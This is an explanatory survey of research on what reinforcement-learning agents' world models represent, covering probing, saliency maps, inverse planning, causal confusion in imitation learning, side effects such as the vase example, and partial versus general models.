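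Predicting one action is a limited test of understanding. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone could follow each step and still miss the larger plan. It proposes that people also be asked what the agent is trying to achieve. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested this with 100 people, using agents trained for four different goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With four existing explanation methods, participants chose the right goal 53.0%, 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For two of the methods, accuracy was well above chance for only one of the four goals.

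## What a learned model shows about what matters to the agent

An engineer who correctly reads part of a robot's model can still be wrong about the robot's goals. The model may represent things that don't matter to the robot and omit things that do.

### Present, used and valued

A learned model can contain a variable that the agent doesn't use, or one that it uses but doesn't value. A variable is present if someone can recover it from the model's latent state. The agent uses it if changing the model's record of it changes what the agent does or how highly the agent rates a situation. The agent values it if the reward depends on it directly, not only through its effects.

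| Variable | Present | Used | Valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| The song, in a model that reconstructs everything the robot senses | Yes | No | No |
| The door | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the package has reached the desk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A song that earns a bonus whatever the robot does | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

A model trained by reconstruction stores the song because it is part of the observation, even if the policy never responds to it. The robot responds to the door, but only because the door affects the delivery of the package. Directly in front of the door, the loaded robot's value is 0.32 higher if the door is open. At the desk, the value is 1 whether the door is open or closed, because the delivery no longer depends on it. An engineer who checked only the position in front of the door might wrongly conclude that the reward includes a bonus for open doors.

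The last row is a counterexample to the second inference. The reward depends on the song, but no action can affect the song, so a model that keeps only what the policy needs can leave it out. A model can also omit something useful because the benefit of including it is too small, which is why the delivery robot's best construal omitted the battery.

### Why a variable is in the model or missing from it

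To interpret what a model contains, it helps to know how training put it there. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates three things to find out about a variable:

- Reachability: could the model have identified the variable from its training data and targets?
- Admission: can a simple probe recover the variable from the trained latent state?
- Assignment: if the model could have learned the variable in several ways, which one did it use?

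A model can learn about its environment in several ways, which Vakalis calls "routes". An object's colour is visible in every image, but the model has to remember an instruction shown only once. It can infer friction, which is never visible, from how things move. A reward or value target can also lead the model to learn something that reconstruction neglects.

The main experiments used a small DreamerV3-style model and artificial images. Four slowly changing numbers determined part of each image, and a much more prominent distractor determined the rest. Vakalis used R² to measure how well a linear probe recovered the numbers. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A probe applied directly to the images reached about 0.85, so if the latent state lacked the numbers, the cause was the training, not the images.

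The model also had to predict a target computed from the four numbers. The probe recovered all four numbers with an R² of 0.765 when the target was all four, but only 0.10 when the target was a single value, a fixed combination of the four. The single value had still affected the latent state, since the probe recovered that combination with an R² of 0.487. The two models also differed in how they encoded and predicted the target, so this comparison alone does not show that the number of values in the target made the difference.

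Vakalis then varied only the number of independent targets. With one, two, three and four of them, the latent state gained one, two, three and four directions, meaning independent combinations of the four numbers. Giving a single target more weight still added only one direction, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. If L is the vector of the four numbers, with covariance matrix Σ, and the targets are Y = UᵀL, the number of independent targets is

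rank(UᵀΣU)

Two targets that are always proportional to each other therefore count as one. Averaged over three runs, the same pattern appeared when the model's value network made the predictions, although the probe recovered the numbers less accurately.

In the delivery robot example, position, package, door and battery all affect a state's value, but that value is a single number, so different states can share it. The value is 0.58 both when the robot is directly in front of a closed door and when it is one step further back. A model trained only to predict the current value doesn't need to distinguish these positions, although position matters elsewhere. This is consistent with value equivalence, which can use many value functions at once and so place many constraints on a model.

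The count applies only to what the model has not already learned in another way. In a different environment, all four relevant numbers were directly visible in every observation. Reconstruction alone put them into the latent state because they were visible, so their presence there does not show what the task required.

A model can also fail to learn a variable that can be estimated from its data. In another experiment, a hidden coefficient determined how strongly each value of a signal depended on the previous one. A simple calculation from successive observations recovered the coefficient with an R² of 0.81, but a probe found it in none of the five models trained only to predict what came next. Learning it would have lowered their loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis made the coefficient a prediction target, the model learned it in one run, with an R² of 0.78. In a second run, the model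 memorised its training episodes instead, and learned the coefficient only when the weight on that target was ten times as large.

To test assignment, Vakalis constructed a variable that the model could learn either from single images or from changes over time, and measured how much the loss would rise without each source. The preregistered prediction was that the model would use the source whose removal would raise the loss more. Instead, it used single images in both settings, including the one where removing the information over time would raise the loss more. That information was sufficient by itself, because a model trained without the single-image source recovered the variable with an R² of 0.90. The usefulness of each source is therefore not enough to predict which one a model uses.

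Chance also affects whether a probe finds a variable in a model. In one setting, Vakalis trained 20 models with the same architecture, data and schedule, and the probe found the variable in nine of them. The task was the same for all 20, so the variable's importance to the task cannot explain the difference.

These results come from small models in artificial environments, and the result about the hidden coefficient comes from an exploratory study of one environment. The results also depend on a linear probe and a threshold. In one test, the information over time slightly improved a model's predictions although the probe found no sign of the variable, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. The information may also be in another part of the network. When the network that predicted the target could read the whole latent state, the model met the target using its recurrent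 part, and the four numbers were still missing from the part Vakalis tested.

A model may also omit something because of how the agent behaves. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that before interpreting a latent state, we should ask whether it describes the environment, the agent or both together. In their example, an agent gets a noisy reading of a hidden bit at each step and can either reset the bit to a random value or leave it alone. If the agent can leave the bit alone for any number of steps, it can reach infinitely many degrees of confidence about the bit, and a complete model needs a state for each. If the agent always resets the bit after at most two such steps, the model needs only finitely many states.

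A compact model learned from an agent's experience may cover only situations that the agent's policy produces. If a delivery robot always stops at a desk, its model may omit a staircase beyond the desk, even though falling down the stairs would end the run.

### Reading a latent state and changing it

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to two world models trained on Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise step by step. The table gives the best linear probe's R² for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The last column gives the R² for a probe applied to the raw image.

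| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ball results are good evidence that both models had turned pixels into something more like a position. The paddle and score results are not good evidence of this, because a linear probe can recover both directly from the image.

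How accurately a model represents something is also a poor guide to how much it matters to the agent. The ball's height is the least accurately represented quantity in the table, even though the player loses the ball if the paddle misses it. The displayed score, which doesn't affect how the ball moves, is among the most accurately represented.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses these representations by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state in one layer and measuring how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and shifting the paddle's position had about 16 times the effect of shifting the ball's. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses the representations and relies more on the paddle than on the ball.

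This is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The experiment also measured the model's predictions, not the agent's actions, so it can show that something is used to predict the next image but not that it affects what the agent does.

The relevant direction in a model's state can also change from one step to the next. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, studied a recurrent world model of two moving objects with a 192-number state. They could change an object's predicted velocity by adjusting the state along four directions. After one step, at most 14% of this adjustment (measured by squared size) still lay along those directions, and at least 87% lay along the new directions that the model's dynamics had turned them into. An engineer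 who kept monitoring the original directions would miss most of the change, even though it still affected the model's predictions.

### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how strongly it influences a network's output. An attention map shows the weights an agent uses to select parts of its input. Both are easy to interpret as showing what matters to the agent.

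Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour, but further experiments supported only three of the claims.

Atrey and colleagues tested some explanations of saliency maps by changing the state of a game. In Breakout, the maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be just as prominent. They moved the bricks sideways and found that the highlighting depended strongly on the tunnel's position.

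In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the highlighting on the score stayed almost the same. When they moved enemies closer to the player or further away, the highlighting on the enemies also barely changed, although it had seemed stronger on nearby ones.

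Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these with experiments. Their experiments covered two games and three types of saliency map, but not attention maps, which they included only in their survey. The case against attention maps is therefore less direct, though the same caution seems reasonable.

Later work tested whether the maps at least reflect the network faithfully. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on agents for four games. In one test they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer. A map that hardly changes in this test cannot show what the network has learned. One method's maps depended only weakly on the output layer, and they proposed a correction. In another test they started with a fully obscured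 image and uncovered the pixels that the map rated most important first, to see how quickly the network's output recovered.

Each method's results depended considerably on whether the test measured the value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action. When the delivery robot is directly in front of the door, an open door raises the state's value by 0.32 but raises the advantage of moving forward over waiting by only 0.15. A map of the state's value could therefore make the door look more important than a map of the action's advantage would. Huber and colleagues' tests can show that a map is faithful to a network, but they don't test explanations such as the agent aiming at tunnels, so they don't answer Atrey and colleagues' main criticism.

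### Editing the situation

A more direct test is to change one thing in a situation and see how the agent's assessment changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using an agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent learned with a model-free algorithm, which did not train it to predict its surroundings. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool, and gained or lost 0.1 whenever its health rose or fell.

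Naderi and colleagues edited the agent's observations and compared the values its value network assigned to them. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. If the network had merely associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise the value even without the pickaxe. The table shows how often the values followed the expected order and how often a random order would match it.

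| Edit | Expected result | Matched | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher value if ripe | 99.3% | 50% |
| Inventories swapped between early and late in an episode | Late inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 89.1% | 25% |

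The last row shows why "used" and "valued" need to be separate. Each achievement earns its reward only once, so less reward is left as the agent collects tools and materials. The agent has no memory, and its value network uses the inventory to estimate how far the episode has progressed. Adding a pickaxe therefore lowers the estimated value, even though the agent earned a reward for making each type of pickaxe. An engineer who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the reward penalises owning tools.

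This use of the inventory can outweigh a rule of the game. A wood pickaxe lets the agent collect stone, but the network typically gives a scene with stone a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe than if it doesn't.

Naderi and colleagues also tested water, which the agent needs to stay healthy. In 82% of the scenes, removing the visible water lowered the value most when both the agent's health and its water level were low. We would expect this if the network treats water mainly as a means to health, because water would then matter more when the agent needs it more.

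These edits are better evidence of what an agent uses than a saliency map, because they change meaningful objects and test a stated expectation. But they cover only one trained agent. The diamond, iron and plant tests used scenes from just before the agent collected the item. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine. The value network outputs a single number, and the results show that this number depends on the right combinations of objects. They do not show that the agent can predict what will happen next, although the researchers describe the network as containing a world model.

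### Mistaking inattention for preference

If nobody can inspect an agent's network, its behaviour may be the only evidence of what matters to it. The Crafter agent walked into lava in 69% of its episodes because lava ends an episode without a penalty, while running out of food or water lowers the agent's health and reduces its reward. Someone who saw only the behaviour might think the reward favoured lava. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and collected more diamonds.

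Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring a reward from behaviour, looks for a reward function that would make the observed actions close to the best ones. Most versions assume that the agent has an accurate and complete picture of its surroundings. If a driver crosses an icy patch, the method has to attribute this to what the driver wants, even though the driver may not have considered the ice.

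Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse the problem. They assume that the reward is known and infer what the driver tends to overlook. They start from value-guided construal and add a bias λᵢ for each type of object i. At the start of a trip, the driver chooses a construal C, a subset of the objects, with probability

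π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + Σᵢ λᵢ nᵢ(C) )

VOR is the real return from planning with C minus the number of objects in C, and nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in C. A negative λ for ice means that the driver tends to ignore ice. The driver then follows the best policy for the simplified situation, π_C. An observer can't see the construal, so the likelihood of the observed actions adds up all the possibilities:

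P(actions | λ) = Σ_C π_λ(C | s₁) × Πₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate is the set of biases that makes this likelihood as large as possible.

In the main example, a simulated car earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways with probability 0.4. The best policy avoids both icy patches on the road. A driver with a bias of −10 towards ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, while one with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

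For example, suppose noticing the first patch would improve the driver's expected return by 5, and noticing the second would improve it by 40. Suppose also that representing a patch carries a penalty of 1 and the bias is −10. For the first patch, the exponent changes by 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the odds are about 400 to 1 against the driver noticing it. For the second, it changes by 40 − 1 − 10 = 29, so the driver almost certainly notices it.

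Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases between −50 and 50. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the biases towards ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars, where mistakes are most serious. If noticing a parked car improves the return by 150, for example, then any bias in this range leaves the exponent between 99 and 199. The driver almost always notices the car, so the trips contain almost no evidence about the bias, which would affect behaviour only where overlooking the car did little harm.

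The researchers then gave the behaviour of a driver with a bias of −10 towards ice to an inverse reinforcement learning program. They supplied the true rewards and let the program fit an extra reward for driving on ice between cones, the discount factor, and how randomly the driver acted. The program could therefore explain trips across the ice only as a preference or as random error.

Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed the first and largely avoided the second. It also behaved more randomly and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A poor fit can be a sign that the assumption of full attention is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that the method can fail, so we can't infer from it how often the method fails.

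The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. It recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. However, all the drivers followed the researchers' own model of attention, and each chose one construal at the start and never changed it. The method must also be given the true reward and a list of possible biases.

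That last requirement limits what a learned model can show about a robot whose goals are in doubt. If the delivery robot knocks over the vase, its model may leave out the vase, or the model may include the vase but the robot gets no penalty for breaking it, and the behaviour is the same in both cases.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem about general agents to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a model. Their theorem shows how to find the model, meaning the environment's transition probabilities, from an agent's policy and its goals.

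The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two outcomes. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a closed door opens. The observer asks the delivery robot to wait at the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if its first action is to move back and the door opens at most k times, or if its first action is to move forward and the door opens more than k times. The observer repeats the request with different values of k.

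If the door opens with probability 0.2, the best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 19 and "at most k" from 20 onwards. The point where the robot switches shows that the probability is about 20 in 100. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the theorem allows for some error.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent must observe the whole state, act without randomness and come reasonably close to the best possible success rate on the goals in question. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

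Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that act partly at random, if their success rate is always more than half the best possible. An agent that chose its first action by tossing a coin would achieve half the best rate without knowing anything about the door. The result holds too for agents that cannot see the whole state. The goals still refer to the true state, so, strangely, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

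The theorem gives little support to either inference. It shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The information also covers every goal the agent can pursue, including goals that involve the songs, not only today's delivery.

A capable agent also does not have to know about everything that matters. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 attempts. If an agent handles 101 subgoals in a row and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the theorem guarantees only that its choices reveal this probability to within about 0.0047. That margin is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not show whether the event is rare or impossible.

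## What a model built for one goal leaves out

The delivery robot's small model is sufficient only for the delivery reward. None of its 120 states includes the condition of the vase, so the robot can't foresee breaking it when it compares plans. If the robot does knock the vase over, its record of the trip contains no sign of the damage.

### The vase and the reward

Whether the robot can avoid the vase depends on both its model and its reward.

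| | Reward ignores the vase | Reward penalises breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Model omits the vase | The robot can neither foresee nor report the damage | The robot learns that one spot is sometimes costly, but not why |
| Model includes the vase | The robot can foresee and report the damage, but has no reason to avoid it | The robot can foresee the damage and has a reason to avoid it |

In the top right cell, suppose breaking the vase carries a penalty of 0.5, and the robot has a 0.3 probability of breaking an intact vase when it passes. The average penalty for passing is 0.15 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is already broken. If the vase was intact on half of the robot's past trips, a model without the vase predicts a penalty of 0.075 in both cases. This makes the robot too careless around an intact vase and too careful around a broken one.

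The vase is a standard example in research on side effects, meaning harm that the reward doesn't account for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can't list a penalty for everything a robot might damage, so the paper discusses penalising the robot's overall impact on its surroundings. One later proposal, relative reachability, penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase is penalised because no action can restore it. But if the delivery robot calculates this penalty with its 120-state model, breaking the vase adds no penalty, because the model treats intact and broken as the same state. A general penalty for side effects therefore needs a model that includes more than the task requires.

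Getting better at deliveries would not make the robot model the vase either. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An agent that does well on average has to remember whatever separates likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Suppose a camera reports an intact vase with probability 0.8 if the vase is intact and 0.2 if it is broken, and both cases are equally common. A robot that knows the vase's condition wins 80% of its bets on the next report. A robot with no memory of the vase wins half, which is 37.5% below the best achievable rate (1 − 0.5/0.8). Any robot that does better than half must have some record of the vase. Deliveries involve no such bets, and Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

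### Telling the robot what else matters

If people think of a problem in advance, they can repair the reward instead of the model. If the reward penalised breaking the vase, the procedure that works backwards from the reward would include the vase, and the model would have 240 states. A factored model would keep the description short even with more objects. Ten more like the vase would multiply the number of states by 1,024, but would add only 400 probabilities per action.

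People could also compare pairs of recordings and let the robot learn a reward from their preferences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes tests of this approach on three robot tasks. Even with many comparisons, the learned rewards could depend on features that were only correlated with what people wanted. For example, if the robot drove slowly in every recording in which the vase survived, it might learn a reward for driving slowly. Demonstrations that people designed for teaching made learning more efficient, but every way of collecting preferences was prone to this problem.

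A third option is for people to influence the choice of variables directly, as they do through ConfigWM's clean training images. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written description of the task and uses a language model to select which features to keep. People rarely mention everything they care about, so the method also uses their behaviour. When a person acts differently in two situations, the language model proposes a preference that might explain the difference. Suppose someone steers the delivery robot by hand and swings wide around the vase, but drives straight past an empty stretch of wall. The language model could propose that the person wants to protect the vase, and the method can check this with the person if the model is uncertain. This can identify preferences that people forget to mention, but only if their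 behaviour reveals them.

A robot can also keep the vase in its model without anyone's help by modeling everything its actions affect. This puts the robot in the bottom left cell of the table, where it could at least report the damage.

### Keeping the wrong variable

A model can also keep a variable that only correlated with the right behaviour in training and drop the one that caused it. This often happens in imitation learning, where a robot learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking accurately from the light. It then drives badly, because the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking. If the dashboard is hidden during training, the same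 network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

The delivery robot could make a similar mistake by relying on its own previous action. Suppose an expert drives it nine steps to the desk and then puts the package down. The rule "do the same as last time" correctly predicts eight of the nine actions after the first, or 89%, but a robot that follows it never delivers anything.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of networks that learned simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks that saw it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better on recordings they hadn't trained on, but scored fewer points when they played.

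The researchers also point to results from a driving simulator, where another team had trained networks with and without the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity on recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The number of collisions varied a lot, but the difference in distance was large. Testing on more recordings would not have exposed the problem, because the misleading correlation holds in those too. The correlation fails only once the network's own actions determine its input.

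The proposed remedy trains a single network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset of them. The delivery robot's seven variables have 128 subsets, and each gives a different policy. The robot tries some of these policies in the real environment and estimates how much each variable adds to the reward. Because it fits one weight per variable, it doesn't have to try every subset. It can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The researchers report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner gets into.

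Researchers later looked for less demanding ways to find the real causes of an expert's actions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, only require that someone can choose the robot's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot with six irrelevant cubes that always had the same colours and positions, then changed the scene. Its method, Causal-ACT, succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) instead trains the robot to imitate the action the expert would take if someone set the state to s, which can differ from the action the expert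 usually took in s. For example, a driver may usually be braking when a dashboard light is on, but switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

If a careful expert steered around the vase, a method that selects variables that influenced the expert should keep the vase in its model, but one that tests variables by their effect on the delivery reward would still drop it.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

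These failures raise the question of whether an agent must know the true causes to cope with changes in its environment. Suppose the delivery robot must choose a route before it sets off. The corridor is worth 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed, and a side passage is always worth 0.6. The corridor is therefore the better choice when the probability that the door is open is above 0.6.

An observer can infer what the robot has learned by telling it about changes and watching which route it takes. Suppose the observer announces that someone will prop the door open on a fraction p of trips and leave it alone on the rest. If q is the usual probability that the door is open, the overall probability is p + (1 − p)q. The robot switches to the corridor when this falls below 0.6. If that happens at p = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8q = 0.6, so q is 0.5. The observer then announces that the radio will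 play only quiet music. If the robot still switches at 0.2, it treats the music as having no effect on the door, even if the two were correlated in its experience. If announcing a different time of day moves the switching point, the robot treats the time as a cause of whether the door is open.

Richens and Everitt (2024) use this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models* to prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions almost always determine the full causal graph of everything that influences its reward, together with the probabilities. The decisions of a nearly optimal agent determine an approximate graph, which may omit weak influences. Conversely, an agent with a correct causal model has enough information to decide well after any of these changes.

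The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and only to single decisions that do not affect the environment. It therefore doesn't cover a robot whose movements determine its later rewards, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. It also doesn't provide a way for an agent to learn the graph. If the training data fit several graphs equally well, more data of the same kind will not help the agent choose between them. Because the graph contains only causes of the reward, a robot could adapt perfectly to every change that affects deliveries without representing the vase.

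The later theorem about general agents concerns new goals in a familiar environment, which require less causal knowledge. In an example from Richens and colleagues, one variable influences another within the same time step. An agent can predict both variables and plan for any goal without knowing which is the cause, unless someone interferes with one of them.

Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of each action's effects does not generally reveal what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the vase falls with probability 0.3 if the robot passes it and 0.1 if the robot stays away, because people sometimes bump into it. If it falls as the robot passes, the chance that it would have fallen anyway could be anything from 0 to one third. The robot could report that the vase broke, but it could not tell from these probabilities whether it was to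 blame.

### When the goal changes

A robot that works in an office for years will get many different tasks. Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, argue that small models suit such a robot best. A partial model covers only some features of the environment. They call it value-equivalent if the best policy in the model is also optimal in the real environment, which is a simpler requirement than the one Grimm and colleagues use. It is minimal if it contains only the features needed for this. In their example, a squirrel has to reach a nut while a hawk flies back and forth overhead at five times its speed. The squirrel needs to know its own position and the hawk's position and direction, but it can ignore the clouds, the wind and the weather.

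One experiment compared three agents that had to reach a goal in one room while balls moved around in another. The first, a regular agent, trained its encoder to support both its world model and its value estimates. The second used only the value estimates to train its encoder. The third did the same, but also trained with balls of four different colours. When tested without the balls, the regular agent failed completely, the second did better and the third did best. The third agent also handled new colours and boxes instead of balls without difficulty.

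In a further test, the agents had to pick up a key before the goal gave any reward, which made the key newly relevant. After more training, the third agent adapted fastest and the regular agent did not adapt at all. An agent can therefore still learn about things its model left out, at least if the new reward makes their importance clear. But Alver and Precup acknowledge that they did not test long sequences of tasks, for which an agent would have to build up a set of small models.

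A change of goal can also require finer distinctions in an unchanged environment. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) defines a "telic state" as a group of ways of behaving that serve the goal about equally well. Its example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line and whose goal is to end up between 1 and 3 rather than between −3 and −1. The agent can adjust the average size and the spread of its steps. If it ignores differences in probability below 0.1, there are three telic states: policies more likely to end in the good region, policies more likely to end in the bad one, and policies about equally likely to end in either.

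The agent can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the researchers moved the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5, the policies that favoured it were too far from the agent's current one. Their algorithm then added a telic state in between, which the agent could reach first. This is only a small example, but it shows that the right amount of detail can depend on how easily an agent can change its behaviour.

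### A model that grows with each task

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents MIST-WM, a system built on DreamerV3 in which a single world model grows as tasks arrive. For robot-arm tasks, its latent state starts with 512 numbers and gains 32 with each new task. The system learns a mask for each task, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each number, and the policy receives only the masked latent state. Training favours masks that help to predict the reward and reflect the task description, and penalises the sum of their weights. Before learning a task, the agent also tries out skills, such as lifting cubes of different weights, that reveal hidden properties.

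Under the formal definition, the mask should keep the variables that directly affect the reward and the direct causes of those variables one step earlier. For the delivery robot, these are position, package, door and battery. But the training score measures how well the model predicts each reward from the latent state at the same moment. The door affects only later rewards, so training does little to make the mask keep it.

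The researchers used probes to test what the model represented in a simulated task with cubes. The table gives the R² for some of the properties. The average also includes the gripper's position and orientation, but not the cube's size. DINO-WM predicts the features of a general-purpose image network.

| Property | MIST-WM | Denoised MDP | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
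| Cube orientation | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Cube mass | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| How far the gripper is open | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Cube size | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Average without size | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

MIST-WM captured most of what the task required but largely missed how far the gripper was open. It also had almost no information about the cube's size, which would matter if the next task were to fit the cube into a hole. DINO-WM, which did not select features for the task, represented the size well.

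The researchers tested MIST-WM only in simulation. On eight robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 76% for DINO-WM and 41% for DreamerV3. After some further training, it also succeeded 89% of the time at pushing a coffee cup, although its earlier tasks had involved neither coffee nor pushing. When the researchers removed parts of the world model one at a time, removing the mask hurt performance on new tasks the most.

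### One general model or many small ones

Many researchers would rather give a robot one large model of the world than a small model for each task. Zhu argues that a general agent should acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt it to each new situation. The strongest reason to build a general model is that nobody knows all of a robot's future tasks. With an accurate one, the robot can plan for any of them, including a task that involves the vase, without collecting new data.

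A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this view by showing that a general agent's choices reveal a model of its environment. In 2026 Nayebi proved related results for agents that do well only on average, including agents that see only part of the state. Such an agent's choices may not reveal the exact transition probabilities, but the agent still has to remember what its goals test.

Supporters of small models reply that knowing everything doesn't help a robot that can't use its knowledge in time. In AIhub's *Interview with Safa Alver* (2023), Alver says that human models, from everyday guesses about rain to detailed models of airflow, always rest on a few relevant aspects of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) makes a more precise argument. An affordance is an action that is likely to have its intended result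 in the current state, such as picking up a block that has nothing on top of it. The paper's partial model predicts only the results of these actions.

Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions and only one sequence of five solves its task. If it tries sequences at random, it needs 10⁵, or 100,000, attempts on average. If only three actions are worth considering at each step, it needs 3⁵, or 243. But if the partial model excludes an action the task requires, the robot never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try excluded actions, so that it can still find the solution, and adjust how often it does so. They prove that this takes at most about e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed rate, where L is the length of the sequence. For five steps the factor is about 35, so the robot would need at most about 8,600 attempts if the three actions were enough.

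One experiment compared partial and full models on a simulated table where a robot had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action. In the partial version, it first suggested which actions were possible. With three blocks, the robot finished in five steps on average with the partial model, but never finished within ten steps with the full one. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the partial model and −0.84 with the full one. These averages come from only four runs, and each search was very short. When a program supplied the correct list of possible actions, the three-block task took two steps, so the language model's suggestions were far from perfect.

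This is good evidence for considering fewer actions during planning, but it isn't evidence against a general model, because the same language model made the predictions in both versions. MIST-WM combines the two approaches. Its DreamerV3 model learns to reconstruct the whole image, and the mask then selects what the policy receives. Its latent state could therefore include a vase's condition even if the current task's mask hides it, and a later task could use a different mask.

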